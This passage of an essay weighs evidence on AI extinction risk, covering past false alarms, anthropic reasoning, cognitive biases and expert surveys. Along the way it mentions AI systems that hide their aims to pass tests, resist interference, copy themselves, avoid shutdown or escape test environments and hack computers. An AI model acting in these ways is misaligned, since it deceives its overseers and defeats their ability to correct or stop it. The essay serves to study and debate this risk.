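Another alarm came from the American atomic bomb project in 1942, when Edward Teller warned that a bomb might heat the air enough to make its nitrogen nuclei fuse, starting a reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, thought it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The physicist Hans Bethe estimated that the chance was very low. But Wiescher and Langanke (2024),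 in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, point out that when the first bomb exploded in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The flash lasted so long that James Conant, another of the project's leaders, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller explained the reasoning in a secret report the following year. The reaction could spread only if fusion produced energy faster than the hot air lost it as radiation. Where they lacked measurements, they chose the assumptions that made the danger look greatest, and the air still lost energy faster than fusion produced it. They still asked for more research, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In the 1950s, scientists at Oak Ridge measured the reactions and found fusion even less likely than the report had assumed.

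Biologists raised the next alarm about their own work. In July 1974, a group of American scientists called for a halt to some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that the experiments might make harmless microbes cause cancer or resist antibiotics. *The Andromeda Strain*, a popular story about a deadly microbe, added to the public's fear. Scientists everywhere observed the halt, and in February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California decided that the work could resume under strict rules. Paul Berg, a biochemist who helped lead this effort, wrote in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004) that researchers had since done hundreds of millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health.

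The warning about the ozone layer was correct. In 1974 chemists worked out that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans would damage the layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) issued its first global statement on the danger in 1975 (WMO, 2025). Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and every country eventually joined the treaty, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic and by 2040 over most of the world. Weather made the losses worse in 2026, but NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency, reports that long-term recovery is still on track.

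The year 2000 bug is harder to classify. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so engineers warned that these programs would mistake 2000 for 1900. By common estimates, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. One exception was a computer in Sheffield that miscalculated the results of Down's syndrome tests for about 150 pregnant women.

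The last alarm concerned "grey goo", a swarm of microscopic machines that would copy themselves until they had consumed all life. The engineer Eric Drexler described the danger in *Engines of Creation* (1986), but later complained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004) that such talk had hampered rational debate and distracted people from more serious questions about nanotechnology. He and Chris Phoenix had concluded that machines that didn't copy themselves could build things molecule by molecule more simply and efficiently. This gives manufacturers a reason not to build the dangerous kind, but it doesn't prove that nobody could. AI companies, by contrast, have strong commercial reasons to build systems that plan and act by themselves.

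### Which cases count?

It is hard to get a starting estimate for AI by counting how often such warnings came true, because people can score the same six cases very differently.

| Warning | How a sceptic might score it | How a worried person might score it |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombs are possible | Correct | Correct, though experts dismissed it |
| A bomb could ignite the air | False alarm | False alarm, but worth checking |
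| Altered microbes could cause plagues | False alarm | False alarm, but the caution cost little |
| Some gases destroy ozone | Correct | Correct, and people acted in time |
| Computers will fail in 2000 | False alarm | Correct, and people acted in time |
| Grey goo could consume all life | False alarm | Untested, so leave it out |

The sceptic counts two correct warnings out of six, or 33%, while the worried person counts three out of five, or 60%. Both percentages are calculated correctly, but from different lists of warnings. Someone could lower either figure by adding failed predictions of mass famine, or raise it by adding early warnings about asbestos or leaded petrol.

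A list of well-known dismissals also makes experts look worse at judging strange ideas than they are. People remember Rutherford's remark because he turned out to be wrong, but hardly anyone remembers the many times a famous physicist dismissed a strange idea and was right.

A completely prevented disaster can also look like a false alarm, because nothing happens in either case. To tell the two apart, you need to know what would have happened without the precautions. Sceptics of the spending on the year 2000 bug point out that some countries spent far less than the United States and had few problems. Defenders reply that those countries used fewer computers and benefited from repairs that big software companies made for all their customers. Scientists could measure both ozone-destroying gases and the damage to the ozone layer, so hardly anyone calls that danger a false alarm.

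The DNA case offers another kind of test because the precautions didn't last. Berg and Singer (1995) report in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that regulators relaxed the rules as they learned more, until most such experiments were unregulated and good high schools were teaching them. If the strict rules had been preventing plagues, some should have appeared once the rules were relaxed. None did, which is good evidence that the original danger was small.

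The deeper difficulty is choosing a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the chance of a new one. Superintelligence would be a new technology, and no new technology has ever killed everyone. It would also be more capable than people, and several other human species died out after ours spread across their lands. The risk looks tiny if judged by the first class and large if judged by the second, and the past cases don't show which resemblance matters more.

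Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, found this problem when they compared two guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. LeCun argued that countermeasures have followed each technological breakthrough throughout history. In another episode, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that people can recover from a cybersecurity failure but would get no second chance after an existential catastrophe. The history LeCun cited is full of defenders who lost at first and then caught up, so it is weak evidence about a case in which the first loss might be final, unless smaller failures came first and people learned from them.

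### What can survivors learn from surviving?

No past warning that everyone would die has come true. We could not have found otherwise, because if one had, nobody would be alive to count it.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that estimates based on the historical record systematically understate the risk of catastrophes that would leave no observers. The craters we find come from impacts that our ancestors survived. If a much larger impact had sterilised the planet, nobody would be here to measure its crater. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested for this survivor bias when they calculated their limit on the natural risk of extinction.

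The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He gives the example of a man who finds ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but this is no evidence about the diet, because he chose people who were still alive. If he had picked ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100, he would have excellent evidence that the diet was healthy. Thomas thinks humanity's position is closer to the second case, because nobody searched for a planet with survivors and then placed us on it.

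An invented calculation shows how this works. Suppose you think there is an even chance that you live in a safe world, where the risk of extinction is 1 in 1,000 per century, or a dangerous one, where it is 1 in 10. People in the safe world have a 98% chance of lasting 20 centuries, and people in the dangerous world have a 12% chance. If you find yourself alive after 20 centuries, the probability that your world is the dangerous one falls from 50% to about 11%:

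0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.98) ≈ 0.11

Survivors in a safe world and in a dangerous one would both look back and see no extinction, as Ćirković and colleagues emphasise. But a dangerous world would rarely have survivors this late, so our survival makes it more likely that we live in the safe one.

Thomas extends the argument to events that only sometimes kill everyone, such as very large eruptions. Survivors in a violent world will tend to have had fewer eruptions than such a world usually produces, so their record makes it look safer than it is. But long survival is also evidence against living in a violent world. He shows that the two effects cancel out, so the observed frequency is a fair guide. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an essay on an online forum, also argues against correcting for the anthropic shadow, though its author is extremely uncertain.

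Thomas makes the stronger case, but it matters more for volcanoes than for AI, because his method requires a long record of exposure to the danger.

### What if the safety argument is wrong?

Scientists can sometimes calculate that a disaster is extremely unlikely, as Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did for the atmosphere. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure assumes the calculation is right. To find the overall risk, you also need to allow for a mistake:

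P(disaster) = P(disaster, if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster, if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at 1 in a billion. You think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. Multiplying these gives a 1 in a million chance that the argument is flawed and disaster happens. The total risk is about a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

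A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. High stakes don't prevent mistakes. In 1954, designers at the laboratory that had correctly ruled out a burning atmosphere predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test would produce an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. It produced 15, because they had overlooked how one form of lithium would react, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

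A second, independent argument can reduce this kind of doubt. Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Its defenders argued that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once. If that was wrong, they said, cosmic rays should already have created similar black holes that destroyed dense stars, yet astronomers can still see those stars. Both arguments would have to fail for the collider to be dangerous. If they were independent and each had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance that both failed would be 1 in 10,000.

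Separate arguments that an AI system is safe may all fail for the same reason. A developer might cite good test results, written reasoning from the model that shows nothing suspicious, and months of trouble-free use. A system that was hiding its aims could produce all three, so together they are weaker evidence than three independent arguments would be.

The formula also applies to confident opinions about superintelligence. Suppose a sceptic has an argument that it could never cause extinction, is 90% sure the argument is right, and would put the risk at 5% if it were wrong. The sceptic's estimate should be 0.5%, not zero. Suppose somebody else has an argument that extinction is 99% likely, is 80% sure the argument is right, and would put the risk at 10% if it were wrong. That person's estimate should be about 81%. Allowing for mistakes moves extreme estimates towards the middle, and Ord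 and colleagues note that it usually makes little difference to moderate ones.

### Biases in both directions

Psychologists have found several habits of mind that could make people fear AI too much. One is the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a detailed story more likely than a simpler one that it contains. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked other forecasters how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then break off. The second group gave higher estimates, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. A vivid account of an AI that escapes, bribes a laboratory and releases a virus can persuade people in the same way, even though each added detail makes it less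 likely. A reassuring account of exactly how engineers will catch every fault can have the same effect.

Bostrom warned in 2002 of a "good-story bias". If films and novels shape what people find plausible, people will overestimate the likelihood of futures that make good stories. He observed that films hardly ever show humanity going extinct suddenly, with no warning and no heroes, because nobody would enjoy watching it. This cultural bias would therefore make people overestimate the chance of a war against robots and underestimate the chance of a quick, dull extinction.

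Yudkowsky described a related mistake in 2007, which he called generalising from fictional evidence. He objected to starting discussions of AI with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, as if the films were past events to learn from. Scriptwriters chose what happened in them, so they are no more evidence that AI will rebel than Asimov's stories are evidence that it will follow three laws.

Other habits could make people fear AI too little. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that Fermi first responded to the idea of a chain reaction with "Nuts!" When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said it was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi replied that 10% was not remote "if it means that we may die of it". The page argues that Fermi, who to his credit later changed his mind, had no physical argument for his answer and was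 probably reacting to how crazy the idea felt. The story is a reason to examine a strange claim before rejecting it, but not to believe it, since most ideas that feel crazy are wrong.

People also respond weakly to the size of a disaster, a tendency psychologists call scope neglect. In one study, people said they would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. They were probably picturing one oily bird each time. Someone who pictures extinction as an ordinary disaster with more deaths may give it too little weight, even if they estimate its probability carefully.

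Nobody knows how strongly each of these biases affects the argument over AI, so we can't correct for their combined effect. It is also easier to accuse opponents of bias than to answer their arguments. The conjunction fallacy is the most useful of these biases because we can check whether a person rates a detailed scenario as less likely than the general outcome.

### Can any evidence count against the claim?

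Critics often call the extinction claim unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could show it to be false. If AI causes no disaster this year, believers can say that it isn't yet powerful enough, and if a model behaves well in a test, they can say that it is pretending. The claim also couldn't be confirmed after the fact, because nobody would be left to do so.

The last of these complaints would apply equally to full-scale nuclear war, which nobody has tested, yet scientists can study how smoke behaves and how crops respond to cold. The physicists at Oak Ridge measured how nitrogen fuses without igniting the atmosphere. Researchers can likewise test parts of the argument about AI. If the argument is right, AI should become increasingly useful for building AI, and systems that plan better should more often seek access they don't need, resist interference and recognise tests, unless training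 prevents it. If the critics are right, such behaviour should become rarer as engineers correct it, and should stay rare when models do real work with nobody watching.

The complaint about pretending is more serious. If bad behaviour in a test raises your estimate of the danger, good behaviour has to lower it, at least a little. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. You expect a dangerous model to misbehave in 50% of tests and a safe one in 10%, perhaps through confusion. Your estimate should then rise to about 56% if the model misbehaves and fall to about 12% if it behaves well.

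If you think a dangerous model would usually hide its aims, you might expect it to misbehave in only 15% of tests. Bad behaviour should then raise your estimate of the danger only to 27%, and good behaviour should lower it only to 19%. So people who dismiss good results because models may hide their aims should also be less alarmed by bad ones. It is better to find tests that a model can't recognise, or to look inside the model for concealment.

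Sceptics can protect their views from evidence in the same way. If they claim that people will fix the problems in time, they can count every failure as a problem that people then fixed. Both sides would be more credible if they said in advance which results would change their minds.

Evidence may help resolve disagreements about existential risk. Koçak and colleagues had language models break down the arguments of podcast guests and find where optimists and pessimists disagreed. About two-thirds of the underlying disagreements were about causes and forecasts, 19% were about present facts, and 11% were about values. The guests on one podcast don't represent all experts, and the models may have misread some of their arguments. But if the result is roughly right, most of the dispute is over questions that events and experiments can gradually answer, though perhaps not soon enough.

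### Acting without a trusted probability

People often have to act before they have all the evidence. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA launched in 1986 although engineers had warned that cold weather might cause its seals to fail. The shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people on board. Like people who warn about AI, the engineers had no large statistical trials to support them. The paper argues that doing nothing is also a choice, and that managing risk normally involves rough and disputed probabilities.

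One approach is to compare expected losses, multiplying the size of each loss by its probability. A 1% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive is an expected loss of 82 million lives. This makes small risks of extinction look very important, even without counting future generations.

The same arithmetic can lead to absurd results. In a thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to use magic powers to kill a trillion people if you refuse. Even if you think there is only a 1 in a billion chance that he is telling the truth, the expected loss from refusing is 1,000 lives, so by this reasoning you should hand over your wallet. If you hesitate, he can always threaten more people.

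Critics sometimes say that the case for worrying about AI works like this. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the claimed probabilities are far from tiny, and *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* agrees that a remote possibility would not be worth thinking about. The reply works only if the higher estimates deserve some trust. Someone confident that the risk is one in a billion can still reject the argument as a kind of mugging, though Ord and colleagues' formula shows how hard it is to justify such confidence.

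Ord and colleagues' formula raises a similar worry, because no argument can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They answer that nobody has suggested how it could, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. Superintelligence is different because people have described how it could cause extinction, even if some of the steps are doubtful.

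Precaution is an alternative to calculating expected losses. Under the version that governments adopted in Rio in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. But caution has its own risks. Stopping AI research could delay treatments for diseases, and if only the careful companies stopped, the careless ones would take the lead.

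The rules that followed Asilomar are a good model because they were reversible. Regulators started with strict rules and relaxed them as the evidence came in. Berg and Singer contrast this with other hazards, where rules sometimes arrive only after the damage or remain long after scientists know the risk is minimal. A pause that turns out to be unnecessary wastes time and money, but unlike extinction, it can be reversed.

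Berg doubted that the Asilomar approach would work for every dispute. The scientists there reached agreement before determined opposition had formed, and he thought later controversies involved too much economic self-interest and moral conflict. AI companies have far more money at stake than the biologists of 1975 did, which makes a voluntary halt much harder to keep.

Some measures make sense whoever is right about extinction. Companies that test AI agents need environments the agents can't escape, because an agent that gets out and hacks a stranger's computers does harm even if AI never threatens humanity. Reporting incidents promptly, letting outsiders check safety claims and keeping a reliable way to shut systems down would also prevent ordinary damage, and would produce better evidence about the larger danger.

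A long international ban on training more powerful models is different, because it would require enormous sacrifices and its main benefit would depend on the size of the risk. Reducing a 1% risk of extinction by a tenth would save about 8 million lives in expectation. If the risk were one in a billion, the same proportional reduction would save less than one.

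## How far can the probability estimates be trusted?

Whether a long ban would do more good than harm depends on a probability that nobody can measure, so researchers have asked people to estimate it. The median answers in the best-known surveys run from 0.38% to 25%, and individuals have given estimates from less than 0.01% to 99.9%.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how people make predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The superforecasters had a proven record of accurately predicting events no more than two years away. Most of the experts specialised in AI, nuclear weapons or biological threats.

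Participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 from several causes. The organisers counted fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The table gives the median answers. The overall figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
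|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered disease | 0.01% | 1% |
| Any cause | 1% | 6% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity (4% against about 2%), but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to kill nearly everyone. They also ranked nuclear war well above engineered disease as a cause of extinction, whereas Ord ranked engineered disease above nuclear war as a cause of existential catastrophe.

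The figures for AI are less precise than they look. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues give margins of error running from 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts and from 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters. A slightly different group of AI experts could easily have produced a figure of 1% or 8% instead of 3%.

The organisers hoped the two groups would learn from each other. They offered prizes for persuasive arguments and for correctly guessing what other participants would say, because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. Four months of discussion hardly moved either side. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this less puzzling if participants were looking for confirmation of what they already thought, on questions where nobody would soon prove them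 wrong, than if they were patiently weighing evidence. Those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. These patterns count against the worried side in particular, but the superforecasters were just as hard to persuade.

Astral Codex Ten quotes an unflattering account of the debate by Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters. He didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. The organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions, and many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype. ChatGPT came out a month after the tournament ended. When the organisers asked a few participants again in May 2023, most kept their old forecasts.

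The experts' median estimate was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war. People who gave a high estimate for one danger also tended to give high estimates for the others, so part of the gap may reflect how dangerous people think the world is in general.

### What other groups have answered

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 took part. It repeated the survey in 2024 but had not released the results when it published its *FAQ* on the method.

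In the 2023 survey, each researcher answered one of three versions of a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% for two versions and 10% for the other. Grace and colleagues report that 68% of respondents thought a good outcome was more likely than a bad one if machines came to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Almost half of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to something extremely bad, such as extinction.

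Researchers may have become more worried since then. In 2023, 35% told AI Impacts that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys asked different questions, so the higher figure is only suggestive evidence of growing worry.

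The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly questions the same group of people, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It includes more than 300 experts, among them computer scientists, economists and people who work in the AI industry, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, panellists estimated the chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe, killing more than 10% of humanity within five years, under two scenarios. In one, progress is slow and AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the other, AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table shows the median expert's answers from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

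| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If progress is rapid, the median expert expects a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and attributes about two-thirds of that risk to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share is about 30%. Some panellists gave AI a large share because they expected it to play a part in almost any disaster, so their figures probably include wars and pandemics that other people would count separately.

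The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%. So the public is not always more afraid of AI than specialists are.

People who work on existential risk give much higher figures for the worst outcomes. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 published answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%. The question didn't mention AI, so the answers also cover nuclear war, pandemics and any other cause.

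### Hinton, Christiano and LeCun

The estimates of well-known researchers differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, lists figures of 99.9% for Yampolskiy, 46% for Christiano, 10–20% for Hinton and below 0.01% for LeCun.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives Hinton's estimate as 50%. In 2024 Hinton said that he personally thought the risk was above 50%, but that 10–20% seemed reasonable once he took account of other people's opinions. An average of expert estimates may therefore include figures that some experts have already adjusted towards each other's views.

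Christiano's 46% was his estimate, in April 2023, of the chance that humanity would somehow have ruined its future within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI. It isn't an estimate of extinction, and it covers much more than AI turning on people. He separately put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that most humans would die within the same ten years at 20%. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that in September 2026 Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". That warning is more urgent, but it includes no probability to compare with the earlier ones.

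### Why the numbers differ so much

Some of the disagreement arises because the questions covered different outcomes. AI Impacts' survey would count an AI takeover that killed nobody, but the panel's figures include only events that kill hundreds of millions of people. A plague that killed a billion people and left the rest in charge would therefore count for the panel, though not for AI Impacts. AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody knows how much of its 5% refers to literal extinction, and suspects that the share is small because some researchers wrote that they had other outcomes in mind. At least one person at the summit put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely.

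People also make different assumptions about how fast AI will improve. The panel's figure for 2100 is five times higher if progress is rapid. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction rose from 0.38% to 1% when they were asked to assume that AI as capable as people would exist by 2070. The estimates also cover different periods. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% covers a single decade, so he is far more worried than a panellist who gives 10% for the rest of the century.

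The estimates also depend on who chose to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an extreme case. Before an event at Harvard University, audience members answered almost the same question as the researchers in AI Impacts' survey. Their average was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers, perhaps because people who were already worried were more likely to come. The tournament had a milder version of this problem. About 42% of its experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible and treats AI as one of the greatest dangers, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

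Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses the AI Impacts survey alongside the same movement, whose critics complain that talk of distant catastrophes distracts from the harm AI already does. AI Impacts has a good answer to the suspicion that its results came from people who were already worried. The invitation didn't mention risk, and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. The median was also 5% among researchers who said they had thought little or not at all about the effects of machines smarter than people. However, only 15% of the people invited took part, and the other 85% could still differ in some unmeasured way.

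Wording has effects that are harder to explain away. AI Impacts randomly assigned researchers to different versions of its extinction question, so the groups should have had similar opinions. The median estimate was 5% in the group asked for the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment in any way, but 10% in the group asked for the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control AI. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so the researchers seem to have committed the conjunction fallacy, as professional forecasters did in 1982.

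Researchers were just as inconsistent about timing. Those who estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance by 2047. The equivalent forecast for every *occupation* was 2116, even though an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks.

The largest effect appeared in a separate survey of the public by the Forecasting Research Institute. People who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, estimated the risk of extinction as nearly a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. People who write "1%" may often mean "very unlikely", or the examples may have lowered the other group's answers by getting them to think in tiny numbers.

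AI Impacts doubts that this explains its own results. Researchers who meant one in a million would presumably have written 0% or 1%, not 5%, and many gave figures far above 10%. But neither its survey nor the main tournament included a version that asked for odds. A member of the Institute's staff said that the size of the effect had surprised the organisers, and guessed that experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible. That guess needs testing, because a median of 3% means very little if the same people would have answered 1 in 50,000 when asked for odds.

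### How accurate have the forecasters been about AI?

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute compared these outcomes with the forecasts. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the results AI later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
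| Its score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts and the superforecasters both badly underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. But across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts were more wrong than the superforecasters about climate technology, such as machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters from both groups easily beat members of the public but did not beat two crude rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that existing trends would continue.

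Later forecasts about AI have had the same fault. In a 2025 survey cited by *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of experts gave AI a 30% chance or less of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. AI solved one about a year later. In spring 2026, panellists predicted the length of software tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

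These mistakes should make people somewhat more worried. If the panel is right that rapid progress makes a catastrophe several times more likely, a forecaster who keeps underestimating progress is probably underestimating the danger too. But the mistakes don't settle the main disagreement, because most participants in the tournament already expected AI to match people by 2100 and differed over what would happen afterwards.

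The most accurate forecasters disagree about the long run. The Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of any long-term risk.

More questions of this kind may not help much, because accuracy scores hardly register the difference between one small probability and another. A common method squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If AI hasn't caused extinction by 2100, the two main forecasts will score:

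3% forecast: (0.03 − 0)² = 0.0009

0.38% forecast: (0.0038 − 0)² ≈ 0.00001

Someone who had said 50% would score 0.25, so by comparison both forecasts would look almost perfect. You could instead test a forecaster on many unlikely events. Suppose she gives a 3% chance to each of 38 unrelated disasters and none of them happens. That is only weak evidence against her, because if her figures were right, there would be a 31% chance of no disasters (0.97³⁸). Roughly a hundred such events would have to not happen before that chance fell below 5%. Even then, she might judge AI well despite being bad at judging other risks, such as earthquakes.

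### Why argument changes so few minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again to find out why thoughtful people disagree. It brought together 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI, to read, write and talk on video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant 31. Their estimates of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 changed little. The sceptics' median went from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4, not because of the discussion.

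The study makes some popular explanations for the disagreement less likely. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so they weren't simply misunderstanding each other. Both groups also gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work, so the sceptics weren't expecting AI to stall.

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that events would answer by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The Institute gives an example of a useful crux for a worried person who puts the risk at 25%. There is a 20% chance that some reassuring event happens, in which case the estimate falls to 6.2%. If it doesn't happen, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The average has to equal the starting point, or the person should have changed the estimate already:

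0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

One of the best questions the two groups found for narrowing their disagreement was whether METR or a similar organisation would discover that AI could do dangerous things such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The Institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair of participants by only about 1.2 points. The break-ins of 2026 are partial evidence of such abilities, but OpenAI could still switch its agents off.

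Much of the disagreement came from the two groups' different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the large animals that died out when humans arrived, and gave more weight to theory. Events by 2030 are unlikely to show which reference class is right.

Over a thousand years, the groups' estimates were close. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people miserable within that time. But the median sceptic gave 2450 as the year when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median worried participant gave 2045. So the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% mostly reflects a belief that people have plenty of time.

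### Should governments use these numbers?

Campaigners already use the estimates to argue for laws. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt. They write that many experts see around a 10% chance of extinction, and that accepting such a risk would be "wholly inconsistent with how we manage other risks". Nuclear regulators, for example, require strict precautions against accidents that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people.

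The comparison with nuclear regulation is fair if the 10% is right. But that estimate relies on the AI Impacts survey, which asked either about "extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction only as an example, or about extinction and disempowerment together. Nuclear regulators also work with failure rates for pumps and valves that engineers have tested thousands of times.

Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who expect AI to spread slowly, think governments shouldn't base policy on such estimates, as they explain in their July 2024 essay "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy". Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes among similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from well-tested physics. Forecasters of AI extinction have no comparable past cases or well-tested theory, so they rely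 on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a feeling turned into a number. They also believe that a democratic government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a speculative belief that reasonable citizens can reject. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

AI Impacts replies that governments can't avoid guessing. A government that lets companies build ever more powerful AI is guessing that the danger is small enough, even if no official has written down a probability. Writing one down lets other people see the guess and argue with it.

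This reply is correct, but it proves less than it seems to, because a government can often decide whether the risk justifies a particular measure without choosing between 0.38% and 3%. Suppose a law that lets outsiders inspect AI laboratories would be justified at any risk above 0.1%. The superforecasters and the experts should then both support it. If a worldwide halt were justified only above 2%, the decision would depend on which group was right, and the evidence is far too weak to settle that. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest against the most drastic measures, though rejecting a halt because the risk is "only" 0.38% would rely just as much on a doubtful estimate.

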